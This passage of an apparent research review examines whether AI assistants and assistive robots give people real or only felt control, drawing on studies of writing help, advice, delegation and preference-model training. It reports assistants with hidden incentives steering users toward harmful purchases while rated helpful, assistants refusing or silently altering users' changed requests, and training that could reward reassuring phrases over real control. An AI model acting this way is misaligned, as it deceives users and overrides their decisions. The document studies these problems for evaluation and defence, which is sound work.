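Most of the people in these experiments were young and not disabled. Collier and colleagues describe studies of likely users, which suggest that many want less help than engineers would like to give. Kim and colleagues (2011) had people with spinal cord injuries use a robot arm for three weeks, either steering it by hand or letting it work by itself. The automatic mode took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual steering. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) compared levels of autonomy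 in a robot that feeds people with limited mobility. Participants tended to prefer modes that demanded more effort and gave them more control.

In another study that Collier and colleagues cite, people who could adjust how commands were blended didn't choose the best-performing setting, even after trying it. Dragan and Srinivasa found signs that preferences depend on how accurately the machine predicts the goal and how hard the task seems. It would be reasonable to want less help from a machine that often predicts the wrong goal.

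Collier and colleagues also let their 24 participants set α with a dial while they grasped a bottle or a golf ball. In 54% of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 0.5. Participants chose full or nearly full automation in 20% of trials and fully manual control in 5%. But the dial started at 0.5, and in two thirds of trials participants didn't move it during the attempt, so many may simply have left it there. The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to disabled people, who may experience agency differently.

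People who prefer manual steering don't necessarily do so because it gives them more control. It may give them more control over the movement but less over the outcome, as it did for the man with weak hands who was reaching for a drink. He could still prefer to steer because he enjoys it, wants the practice, or dislikes having a machine move near his face without his say.

His preference might also reflect a loss of control that the success rate doesn't measure. If the automatic mode recognises only cups, someone who has used it for three weeks will know that it can't bring biscuits, but a test that uses only cups won't show this. Satisfaction scores can't distinguish these explanations. An evaluator could ask him why he prefers to steer, then test him in both modes with a range of objects, including some the designers didn't plan for. If the automatic mode gives him more control over what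 he gets, he should know that, but he may still have good reasons to keep the joystick.

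## Findings on writing help, advice and delegated tasks

Someone who writes with a language assistant, or asks it for advice, can reject everything it offers, which gives her good reason to feel in control. Several studies compare that feeling with records of what people wrote or chose. These records mostly show how much came from the assistant, not how much the result depended on what the person wanted.

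### Whose words are in the essay

*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for writing. In the study, 302 native English speakers wrote an argumentative essay of at least 300 words in up to half an hour, with GPT-4.1 available in a chat panel. Before each new request, the writers rated how confident they were that they could complete the essay on their own. At the end, they rated how far they felt like its author and how far they had controlled the writing process. The researchers removed anything in the model's replies that merely restated what the writer had said, then compared each essay with the remaining text for shared three-word sequences and similarity of meaning.

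Confidence held steady for 171 people, fell by at least two points on a seven-point scale for 83, and fell but then recovered for 33. Compared with the steady group, people whose confidence fell used more of the model's wording and ideas and felt less like the author and less in control. So people's sense of authorship and control matched the logs, at least when averaged over groups.

The groups differed much more in how much authorship and control they felt than in how much they copied. A standard conversion of the reported test statistics suggests that group membership accounts for about 20% of the variation in felt authorship and 8% in felt control, but only 4% in shared wording. One reason may be that confidence, authorship and control are all self-ratings, so people who think well of their own writing may rate themselves high on all three.

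The score for shared wording is also a poor guide to who wrote the essay. It measures how much of the model's text ended up in the essay, rather than how much of the essay came from the model. Suppose one writer asks for three very different 300-word drafts and submits one unchanged. Her score is about a third, although the model wrote every word. Another writer asks for a 50-word conclusion and pastes it into her essay, bringing it to 300 words. Her score is 100%, although the model wrote only a sixth of the essay. An evaluator can calculate both shares from the same logs. Without the share of each essay that came from the model, the study can't show whether individual writers claimed too much credit or too little.

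People whose confidence fell asked the model to edit their text more often than the steady group. Those who recovered asked for feedback more often than those whose confidence stayed down. Park and colleagues think this is because feedback leaves the writer to decide what to revise. That is plausible, but the writers chose their own requests, and some may have asked for edits because they were already struggling.

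### Suggestions that arrive before the writer's own ideas

An assistant can also affect what people write about. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written a short post on whether social media is good for society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, a model built on GPT-3 suggested a continuation. The researchers set the model to favour social media for some writers and criticise it for others. In the interviews, the researchers replayed each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking.

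Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion. One admitted drifting from a neutral position but didn't mind, because they could easily have changed the text back. Another had planned to write mostly about benefits but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". A third denied that the assistant had any influence, because they had turned down some of its suggestions.

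Bhat and colleagues analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, 462 of them by people who wrote alone. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent so much time reading suggestions. They also tended to write about the topics it suggested. In the group with the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished posts. Each extra suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on it, roughly two of which the writers had typed themselves.

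The figures for extra words probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because the suggestions built on what people had already typed. Someone who began by complaining about addiction would have seen more suggestions about it. Comparing the groups largely avoids this problem, since the experimenters decided which assistant each person had. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness.

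The writers did control what stayed in the text, so their feeling of control wasn't necessarily wrong. One argued against the favourable suggestions, and another typed fast so that none would appear. But they couldn't control which ideas they saw while they were still working out what to say. Even the writer who argued back was discussing points that the assistant had raised. The interviews and the logs come from different people, and the paper reports no ratings of control for the 829 people in the logs who had an assistant.

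To test real control, an evaluator would tell half the writers to defend social media and half to criticise it, and give each assistant to some writers in each group. If nearly everyone argued the assigned side whichever assistant they had, the suggestions would have influenced their examples but not their position. This test would miss the effect on people who hadn't made up their minds, so the evaluator should also include writers who choose their own side, and record their views before the first suggestion appears.

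### Creative professionals and what they claim

People who use AI in creative jobs often insist that they are in charge. In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues suspected that many of these people were deceiving themselves. They analysed 125 interviews, published by the AI company Anthropic, in which an AI interviewer asked creative professionals about their work. Some interviewees described handing over a large part of a project and then said they made all the decisions.

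The researchers counted phrases like "I use AI" as signs of AI agency and phrases like "I make decisions" as signs of human agency. People often used the first kind when explaining how AI fitted into their work and the second when saying who drove the creative decisions. The questions alone could produce this pattern, because people asked how they use AI will naturally say that they use it.

Nine professionals from similar fields also read 120 of the interviews, with the part about who directed the work removed, and estimated the AI's share of the work. Their estimates averaged 32 out of 100 for ideas and 24 for authorship, but varied widely. Most fields had only one judge, and none of the judges had seen the work itself. One refused on legal grounds to count an AI as an author. Vintar and colleagues conclude that their results only weakly support the idea that professionals understate the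 AI's part, and even that may overstate the evidence.

One of their examples shows why a large contribution from AI needn't mean a loss of control. A client asked a freelance photo editor to add red tape and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress. Photoshop's AI tools generated both after the editor adjusted the prompts, and the job took 15 minutes instead of a couple of hours. The judge put the AI's share at 90 for both ideas and authorship, while the editor claimed to make most of the creative decisions. The editor's claim seems fair. The software did most of the work, but the picture would presumably have had a blue ribbon instead if the client had wanted one.

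### What makes work feel like one's own

In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one recent task done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't, and received 52 complete responses. People felt the work was theirs when they had led it, gone back and forth with the AI, or rewritten what it produced, but not when they had only approved the result. One respondent wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge."

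People didn't seem to need to do all the work themselves to feel ownership of it. Some felt strong ownership of projects they could never have completed alone, such as illustrated books by writers who couldn't draw. When asked about a task they felt they owned, 42% said they could definitely have done it without AI, compared with 63% for a task they didn't, which was often a chore like a routine email. Understanding the work mattered more. One respondent understood so little of some AI-written code that they didn't feel responsible for fixing it.

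The researchers recruited mainly through their own networks and got mostly heavy users of AI, so the percentages may not hold for other people. The respondents were also explaining a feeling after the fact, so someone who never cared about an email may wrongly blame the AI's bland style for their lack of ownership.

People felt less ownership here when they merely approved a text, yet many of the writers who accepted suggestions about social media still felt in control. These findings are compatible because people can know they were free to reject a text and still not feel that it is theirs. An evaluator has to ask about both ownership and control to detect this difference.

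### Advice with a hidden aim

An assistant can change a decision even if the person makes the final choice alone. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants, all running on GPT-4o. About half the participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker for $150 or less, and the rest considered emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

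Each person worked through three scenarios, in which an imaginary user made a request and had four options. The researchers had designed one option to be best and the other three to be harmful in some way. For example, one product might not exist, and another had a subscription that would eventually put it over budget. Participants rated the options, discussed them with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

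The neutral assistant's task was to help people find the most suitable option. The second assistant had a hidden incentive to steer them towards a particular harmful one. The third had the same incentive and a list of known manipulation techniques. In the table, the first two rows for each topic are percentages of decisions, and the other two are percentages of people.

| | Neutral | Hidden incentive | Hidden incentive plus techniques |
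|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Ended up preferring the best option | 48.3% | 14.9% | 15.8% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Ended up preferring the best option | 65.8% | 36.9% | 39.8% |
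| Found the assistant helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

The paper's abstract gives different rates of harmful switching for purchases than the table does, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the second one. The table's figures match the results section and the supplement, and only those figures make the percentages for all outcomes add up to 100.

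The hidden incentive roughly doubled harmful switching for purchases and tripled it for emotional problems. Adding the techniques did not detectably change these rates. The main tests treat each person's three decisions as independent, which overstates their precision, but the gaps are large enough to remain after a correction. Participants had no money at stake and were choosing for an imaginary user, so they may have been easier to sway than real buyers.

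Participants' opinions of the assistants varied much less than their decisions. At least three quarters of every group found their assistant helpful, and the only statistically significant difference in helpfulness was between the neutral assistant and the third one, for purchases. A company that relied on asking users whether their assistant was helpful would have had little warning that two of its assistants were working against them.

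Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers didn't ask participants whether the assistant had an agenda. The percentages in the table come from unprompted remarks, so others may have been suspicious without mentioning it. They also didn't ask participants how much control they felt.

The supplement shows that all three assistants, including the neutral one, were instructed to make users feel they had reached the conclusion on their own. This can't explain the differences between the groups, since the wording was the same for all of them. But the experiment had no assistant without the instruction and no group that decided without an assistant, so it can't show whether the instruction made people feel more independent than they were, or whether it made the hidden incentive more effective.

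The experiment shows how far the final choice depended on the assistant's goal, much as reversing a system's verdict on some X-rays would show how far a doctor follows it. Everyone in each scenario had the same request, so the experiment also doesn't show how far the choice depended on what the person wanted.

### Influence that people did report

In another experiment, people did report more influence when they had been influenced more. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) had 240 people with some investing experience rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. There was no correct order. The researchers assigned the assistant one of the six possible orders, in rotation, to argue for, and its ranking appeared on the screen next to the participant's.

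For half the participants, the assistant related its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, age and income. Separately, it adapted its style to their personality for half the participants. The facts about companies and the method for assigning recommendations stayed the same. Adapting the style had no reliable effect on rankings after correction for multiple tests. Of the participants whose arguments were related to their lives, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and on average their rankings moved closer to the assistant's.

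People who heard these arguments also said that the assistant had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as detectably more trustworthy, intelligent or likeable, or its ranking as more correct. Asking only about the assistant's quality would therefore have missed the effect.

Participants may have found this influence easier to recognise than a hidden incentive. They could see both rankings side by side, and they answered a direct question about whether the assistant had affected their decision. Anyone who had just moved a company up the list to match the assistant would have found it hard to deny its influence. Sabour's participants had no stated recommendation to compare their choices with and were not asked this question.

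Recognising the influence did not prevent it. The assistant also had instructions to remind participants occasionally that the decision was theirs. It was theirs, but they still tended to move towards an order the researchers had assigned without regard to what would suit them. Every group got these reminders, so it is unclear whether the reminders made people more careful or more relaxed.

The effect may be smaller than the change from 35.0% to 59.2% suggests. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study also rated how likely they would be to invest in each company. Those ratings moved towards the assistant's recommendation by almost the same amount with and without the personalised arguments (27.6 and 27.4 points on a scale that runs up to 200). The personalised arguments may sway close choices between companies without changing how much people want to invest in them.

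### When an assistant keeps to an earlier decision

People who delegate a task can make a decision freely and still not have it carried out. *When History Overrides Intent* examines this problem for users who change their minds. It draws on 118 public reports about AI assistants, companion apps and role-playing apps, many of which describe software that used earlier conversations to resist a new request. One assistant refused to write another image prompt, listed the user's previous "final" attempts that day, and accused the user of procrastinating. Another brought up an old remark about poor sleep when it refused an unrelated technical request. In some role-playing apps, the user's character stayed in a relationship after the user had chosen to leave.

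The author searched for complaints of this kind, so the collection can't show how common they are. It is also hard to tell from a single report what caused the behaviour. One engineering student got help with an aerospace project only after signing out. The assistant's memory might have been responsible, but the same request can also get different answers by chance.

A refusal is frustrating, but the user at least knows that the task hasn't been done. A silent change is worse for control, because the user may believe that the assistant has carried out their decision. In a test of six models with invented histories, some resisted the new request and others wrote text that followed the old direction.

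The paper distinguishes task completion, which in the investment experiment meant sending a letter, from faithful enactment, which requires the letter to do what the user asked. Contingency (ΔP) is about 0.88 with the assistant that complied and 0.12 with the one that turned cancellations into suspensions. Because everyone in the experiment asked to cancel, these figures assume that a request for suspension would never have led to a cancellation and that the compliant assistant's letters all did what users asked.

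Some people want an assistant to hold them to an earlier plan, and *When History Overrides Intent* treats resistance as acceptable if the user has authorised it. An evaluator can test whether authorisation changes an assistant's behaviour by writing two versions of each history, one in which the user asks the assistant to object if they later change their mind and one in which they don't. An assistant that objects equally often in both is not responding to what the user authorised.

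### Why accepting is not the same as deciding

In most of these studies, the person made the final decision. But an "accept" button lets people choose only between what the assistant offers and what they can do without it, so making the final decision is weaker evidence of user control than designers often claim.

Suppose a woman finds nine in ten arguments for social media convincing, and eight in ten arguments against it. If an assistant shows her ten arguments in favour, she will accept nine and write a favourable post. If it shows her ten arguments against, she will accept eight and write a critical one. She judges every argument honestly, yet the assistant determines which side she takes. If she found only one in ten of the critical arguments convincing, being able to reject arguments would protect her well from the critical assistant, because she would reject nearly everything it offered.

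Acceptance is therefore good evidence of a decision only if the person would have rejected something different. To test this, an evaluator can show some people a draft that does what they asked and others a draft that does something else, then compare how often each group accepts. In the investment experiment, 75% of the people whose assistant could alter the letter sent one that didn't do what they had asked, so a sent letter was very weak evidence that the user had chosen its contents.

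People accept things they didn't choose for several reasons. They may not notice a change, as the experiments on choice blindness show. Accepting is also less work than writing an alternative, and some people interviewed for *Reactive Writers* kept suggestions unless they disagreed with them. Their attention may also fade. One interviewee read each suggestion in full for about four sentences, came to trust the assistant, and then began accepting suggestions without reading to the end.

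Bhat and colleagues propose changes that might make people think more before accepting suggestions. An assistant could complete a sentence at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear, and put ideas that might change that direction in a sidebar. It could also offer alternatives and show how each would alter the text. They haven't tested these proposals. An extra question can also deter people from acting at all, as it did in the investment experiment.

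A test of such a feature should therefore count both the unwanted drafts that people accept and the wanted drafts that they abandon. If an extra question cuts acceptance of altered letters from 75% to 40% but also cuts acceptance of faithful letters from 88% to 53%, people are sending fewer letters of both kinds but are no better at telling them apart.

### Whether people can manage without the assistant

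Someone can have a lot of control while using an assistant and very little once it is gone. In the essay study, people's confidence that they could complete the task on their own fell by an average of 0.115 points per exchange with the model, while their trust in the model rose by 0.111. Over an average of 4.7 exchanges, that adds up to a loss of about half a point in confidence on a seven-point scale.

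Park and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence by comparing themselves with a model that produces polished text in seconds. That wouldn't necessarily make them worse at writing, and some may now judge their own writing more realistically. Nobody tested them without the model afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether they lost ability or only confidence. People's own predictions couldn't replace such a test, because people often don't realise how much they rely on outside help.

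Evidence from the brain doesn't settle the matter either. Bhat and colleagues cite a study by Kosmyna and colleagues that found weaker connectivity between brain areas in people who wrote with a language model than in people who wrote without one. But people who do less of the work will probably show less of the related brain activity, whether or not they could still do all of the work themselves.

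Whether a person has lost something also depends on what they could do before. A writer who could never draw and uses AI to illustrate a children's book is no worse off than before if the tool disappears. A programmer who used to understand a whole project and now depends on an assistant to change any of it has lost something, even if the program does exactly what they want today. An evaluator could test for this by taking the assistant away a week after the project ends and asking the programmer to make one small change to the code.

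## Checking whether training rewards the feeling instead of the control

Developers train many language assistants partly on what people say they like. If people like feeling in control, and an assistant can give them that feeling more easily than real control, training may favour the feeling without anyone intending it to.

### How training could favour the feeling

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a preference model to predict those choices and give any answer a score, called its reward. They use these scores to adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring answers more often. Developers also train assistants on other material, such as written principles, but human feedback still plays a central role, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

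Preference models usually assume that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters prefer A 60% of the time, the reward for A comes out higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, regardless of why they preferred it.

An assistant might draft a user's reply to an invitation in one of three ways. The plain draft does what she asked. The reassuring draft usually accepts the invitation, whatever she asked, but comes with a note saying that the decision is entirely hers. In the third version, the assistant asks her a question before writing. All the figures are invented.

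| Behaviour | Raters prefer it to the plain draft | Reward | Felt control (0–100) | Contingency (ΔP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain draft | – | 0 | 60 | 0.90 |
| Reassuring draft | 60% | 0.41 | 74 | 0.20 |
| Question first | 45% | −0.20 | 58 | 0.95 |

Suppose the assistant starts out doing each of these a third of the time. A simple stand-in for training is best-of-N selection, in which the assistant writes N answers and the preference model picks the one with the highest reward. With four answers, the reassuring draft wins whenever it appears at least once, which happens 1 − (2/3)⁴, or 80%, of the time. A mild preference among raters has therefore raised the share of reassuring answers from a third to 80% and halved the average ΔP, from 0.68 to 0.34.

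Training can reward the feeling of control instead of real control only if raters often overlook drafts that ignore the request. This is plausible because most users want to accept most invitations, people often don't notice when their preferences have been swapped, and most people in an earlier experiment found an assistant helpful even when it had a hidden incentive to steer them badly. Felt control must also raise approval, but the evidence for that is less consistent.

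### How cheap the feeling is

In 2018, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with control settings, whether or not the settings worked. A "popularity" slider that put posts in random order raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect. In the study, 762 US adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with no setting, a working slider, a sham slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest average difference in satisfaction between any two conditions was about 0.13 points on the same scale. Follow-up experiments with Twitter users also found small effects. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the sham slider in the earlier study may have been useful. That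 study showed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider let people see more of them.

Participants who used the sham slider had an estimated 12% chance of feeling in control, compared with 8% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The estimated effect of using the working slider was no larger, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects were equal. If they are equal, approval gives a developer no reason to make a slider work. Even a small effect could matter in training, because selection amplifies it.

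People may also settle for a small amount of genuine control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 816 people to predict students' percentiles on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles respectively. Those with the 2-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

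In a third experiment, people were more satisfied with the process when they could adjust the forecasts, and about equally satisfied whether or not their adjustments were limited. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecasts but not necessarily more. Nobody deceived these participants, and those who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts because more of them used it. But if approval behaves the same way elsewhere, training will reward an assistant for offering two percentiles of adjustment and hardly any more for offering ten.

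*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* replicated the main effect but found that letting people influence the algorithm's inputs helped much less than letting them change its outputs. Another replication, *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, only partly confirmed the effect and reported problems with reproducibility.

Giving people more real control doesn't always please them either. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) reports that after people got more control over their news recommender, those who had been dissatisfied with their news upvoted a larger share of it, while those who had been satisfied upvoted a smaller share. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who start at an extreme tend to score closer to average the next time. People may also be unable to tell what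 their settings do. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) cites a study in which users could set how diverse their feed was, but how diverse they thought it was did not correlate with its actual diversity.

### Settings that do less than people expect

Commercial platforms have offered controls that did less than their labels suggested. Hsu and colleagues describe a Facebook "Friends Only" setting that still passed people's data to apps their friends used, which led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement. They also cite Facebook users who thought opting out of personalised adverts would stop the company from tracking them. *Compass* (2026) cites Mozilla's audit of YouTube, *Investigating YouTube's Ineffective User Controls*.

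Sham settings don't always win approval, though. Vaccaro and colleagues found that using the existing controls on real platforms made little difference to people's satisfaction. People often resorted to tricks such as scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

AI companions have a version of this problem that is harder to see. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected the code of twelve open-source projects, including companions, general assistants and components for building them. Some of these systems can wake on a timer and message a user who has gone quiet. If she asks for no more messages, some systems block them in code, while others only add an instruction to the model's prompt, which the model may not follow. In either case, the companion can promise to leave her alone, and the promise probably feels equally reassuring.

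The researchers read the code without running it and excluded commercial products, so they don't report how often such promises fail. They also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions and who typically added enforced limits only after something had gone wrong. An evaluator could set each limit, stay silent for a week and count the messages the companion sends.

### Approval ratings in real conversations

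Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied what happens to people's beliefs, values and actions when they use an assistant. They analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer site from one week in December 2025.

The researchers define someone as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly looked for the potential for disempowerment. Examples include an assistant confirming a delusion, a user relying on it for moral verdicts, and a user letting it script messages to a partner.

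Language models rated each conversation for each kind of potential, from none to severe. More than 95% of the ratings were within one step of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-step scale. Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076%. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

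Some conversations showed signs of actual disempowerment. About 0.048% of conversations contained evidence that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values. Some users regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret something later may never tell the assistant.

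The researchers then examined more than 500,000 other interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds and consistently across topics. Interactions in which users had adopted distorted beliefs also scored above average. Those in which users had acted against their values, or made value judgements that weren't their own, scored well below average. This is partly because the researchers often identified such cases by expressions of regret, and people who regret taking advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

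These ratings support the idea that approval can reward something harmful, but they can't show that the potential for disempowerment caused the approval. Users rated whole conversations and never saw what else the assistant might have answered. Flagged conversations often ran to dozens of exchanges, and people who disliked the answers may have left earlier. People also chose whether to leave a rating, and those who did may not be typical.

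Sharma and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that people may have a robust desire to defer. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. An evaluator could test this by asking people before the conversation whether they want a verdict or help deciding for themselves, and weeks later whether they are glad of what they got. If they consistently want a verdict and remain glad they got one, their approval reflects a considered choice.

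The study also didn't measure felt control. Some of the flagged users called the assistant "Master" and told it "I submit", so their approval is very unlikely to have come from feeling in charge. Disempowerment potential doesn't measure real control as defined here, either. A man who asks for a break-up message and gets exactly what he described has a lot of control over the text, but the conversation might still count as him letting the assistant act for him.

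### What a preference model rewarded

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model favours disempowering answers. They generated 3,600 conversations in which, for example, a user asks the assistant to confirm a claim or tell them what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. One version of Claude wrote 32 answers for each conversation, and another judged whether each answer was disempowering. They then applied best-of-N selection using a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

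The share of disempowering answers the preference model chose did not change substantially as it had more answers to choose from. The share would have risen if the model favoured disempowerment and fallen if it penalised it. For comparison, the researchers plotted a model that always chose a disempowering answer when there was one and a model that always avoided them.

On these prompts, this preference model did not show the strong bias that the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it also did little to protect users. A language model generated the prompts and the researchers selected them for difficulty, so the result may not apply to ordinary requests.

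The judging also shows how easily a test can reward the feeling of control. The researchers found cases where two answers gave identical advice, but the judge classed only one as disempowering because the other added something like "but you know best". Such a phrase might make someone think harder, but it doesn't change the advice. A developer who trained an assistant to satisfy this judge could end up with an assistant that gives the same advice with more reassuring phrases.

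The judge could also count a refusal as a non-disempowering answer. A refusal leaves the user's values alone, but she gets the same result whatever she asked for, so it gives her no control over the answer.

### When serving wishes changes them

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue more broadly that an AI designed to do what people intend can erode their control even if it is truthful and never seeks power. The AI can score better either by changing the world to fit people's intentions or by changing their intentions to fit what it can easily deliver. It can change their intentions because these depend partly on people's surroundings, which include the AI. Over many interactions, people may stop considering some options, and they can't rely on their sense of agency to detect a loss of control.

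For example, suppose the robot arm brings the right drink 95% of the time when the man wants water and 60% of the time when he wants coffee, and otherwise brings the other drink. If he wants each equally often, the arm succeeds 77.5% of the time, and ΔP is 0.55.

Now suppose the arm keeps suggesting water until he wants water 90% of the time. Its success rate rises to 91.5%, although it has become no better at bringing either drink. ΔP is still 0.55, so he hasn't yet lost control over which drink he gets. But if developers then train the arm mainly on the most common requests, its success rate might rise to 99% for water and fall to 30% for coffee. Overall success would rise slightly, to 92.1%, while ΔP would fall to 0.29.

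This shows that the argument is coherent, but the result holds only if the man is easy to persuade, training gives the arm credit for requests it has influenced, and improving the coffee deliveries is harder than changing what he wants. Scoring the arm against a wish he recorded before its first suggestion that day would remove the reward for changing his mind that day. It wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the previous day's suggestions may have affected the wish he recorded.

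Mitelut and colleagues also ran simulations in which an AI recommended actions to simulated people. Small random biases could grow, and the AI could change people's values drastically even when its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than others. But the researchers chose the rules that determine how easily those values change, so the simulations provide little evidence for the stronger claim that AI systems serving people's intentions will converge on removing people's agency. The paper is also mainly about future superhuman systems, not current language models.

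Mitelut and colleagues argue that preserving agency must be a separate goal. They anticipate the objection that people also intend to keep their options open, so an AI that served all their intentions would protect their control. Agreeing that agency needs to be measured separately doesn't require accepting that its loss is inevitable.

### Comparing reward with control

None of the studies discussed here shows that training made an assistant raise felt control while lowering real control. The experiments with sliders and forecasts didn't train an assistant on approval, and Sharma and colleagues measured neither felt nor real control. Wu cites research showing that language models can learn to mislead people through training on human feedback. That research comes closer to showing this effect, but people can misjudge whether an answer is correct and still know how much control they have.

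A developer can check for this problem by comparing several versions of an assistant, ideally copies saved at different points in one training run, since separate products differ in too many other ways. Each version answers the same requests, and the preference model scores the answers. People then use each version in an experiment like the one that compared cursor assistants A and B, so the developer can measure its ΔP and collect ratings of control.

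Applying this check to the three ways of drafting a reply would give the following results, with best-of-N selection again standing in for training.

| Answers to choose from | Average reward | Felt control (0–100) | Contingency (ΔP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 64 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 71 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 73 | 0.23 |

Reward and felt control rise while real control (ΔP) falls, which is the warning sign. If ΔP had risen too, training would have improved both felt and real control. If reward and ΔP had diverged while felt control stayed flat, the developer would need to look for another cause, such as politeness or length.

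Wu found a similar divergence after deliberately corrupting the data used to train preference models. When half the labels were reversed, choosing the answer that the corrupted model scored highest, from up to 64, brought no improvement as judged by a model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Those label errors were random, whereas a preference for feeling in control would be systematic, but in both cases someone looking only at the reward would see progress.

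Measuring how often the preference model agrees with human raters can't replace checking whether it rewards the feeling of control over real control. Wu found that agreement fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed. And if raters prefer feeling in control to having it, a preference model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward the feeling.

To find out whether reassurance is responsible, the developer can edit the answers and score them again. One edit adds "the decision is yours" without changing the draft, and another changes the draft so that it no longer does what the user asked. If the first edit raises the reward by 0.5 points and the second lowers it by only 0.1, the preference model rewards the feeling of control more than the control itself. The developer should also try adding a neutral sentence of the same length, because Wu's corrupted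 models relied more on length. This test is worth running first because it needs no participants, but it only detects reassurance that someone thought to test.

The comparison with real users needs enough attempts to detect a change. If a version succeeds 80% of the time for each of two goals, and the developer collects 200 attempts per goal, its ΔP of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.04. The difference between two such versions then has a margin of error of about 0.11 at the 95% level, even if every attempt comes from a different person. A test of this size can detect the drop from 0.68 to 0.34 but not one from 0.68 to 0.62, so a null result from a small test is weak evidence that control hasn't fallen.

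A fall in control can also be deliberate. A version that stops helping people write threats gives them less control over what it writes, and most developers would want that. Before the test, developers should decide which requests the assistant should follow and calculate ΔP only for those. Otherwise they will be tempted to explain away an unwelcome fall as a safety improvement.

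## Training and choosing assistants by the control they give

Developers could avoid rewarding the feeling of control by training an assistant on an estimate of the control it gives people. The usual measure is empowerment, which measures in bits how much a person's actions could affect the future. An assistant can try to increase empowerment without relying on anyone's approval or guessing what the person wants.

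### From robots to code

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly was too slow for live use, so they used a faster approximation and tested it with people on a difficult simulated remote-control task.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues switched to "effective empowerment", which is how much information a person's actions carry, given how the person actually behaves. This is easier to estimate, and their assistant could handle Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. But the measure leaves out options the person doesn't use. If a man has given up asking his robot arm for coffee, his effective empowerment stays the same when the arm can no longer bring it.

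Ellis and colleagues then applied the idea to an assistant that suggests the next stretch of code. When a programmer's next step is easy to predict, typing it reveals little about how the program will turn out, so the assistant can write it without taking a decision away from her. The assistant should stop and let her choose when the next step is hard to predict.

To teach this, they took finished programs, cut each one at a random point, and had a language model estimate how likely the following text was. They kept the longest continuation that satisfied

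−log₂ p(continuation | text so far) < η

and trained the assistant to write that much and no more. With the threshold η at 0.32, the continuation's probability has to stay above 2^−0.32, or about 80%.

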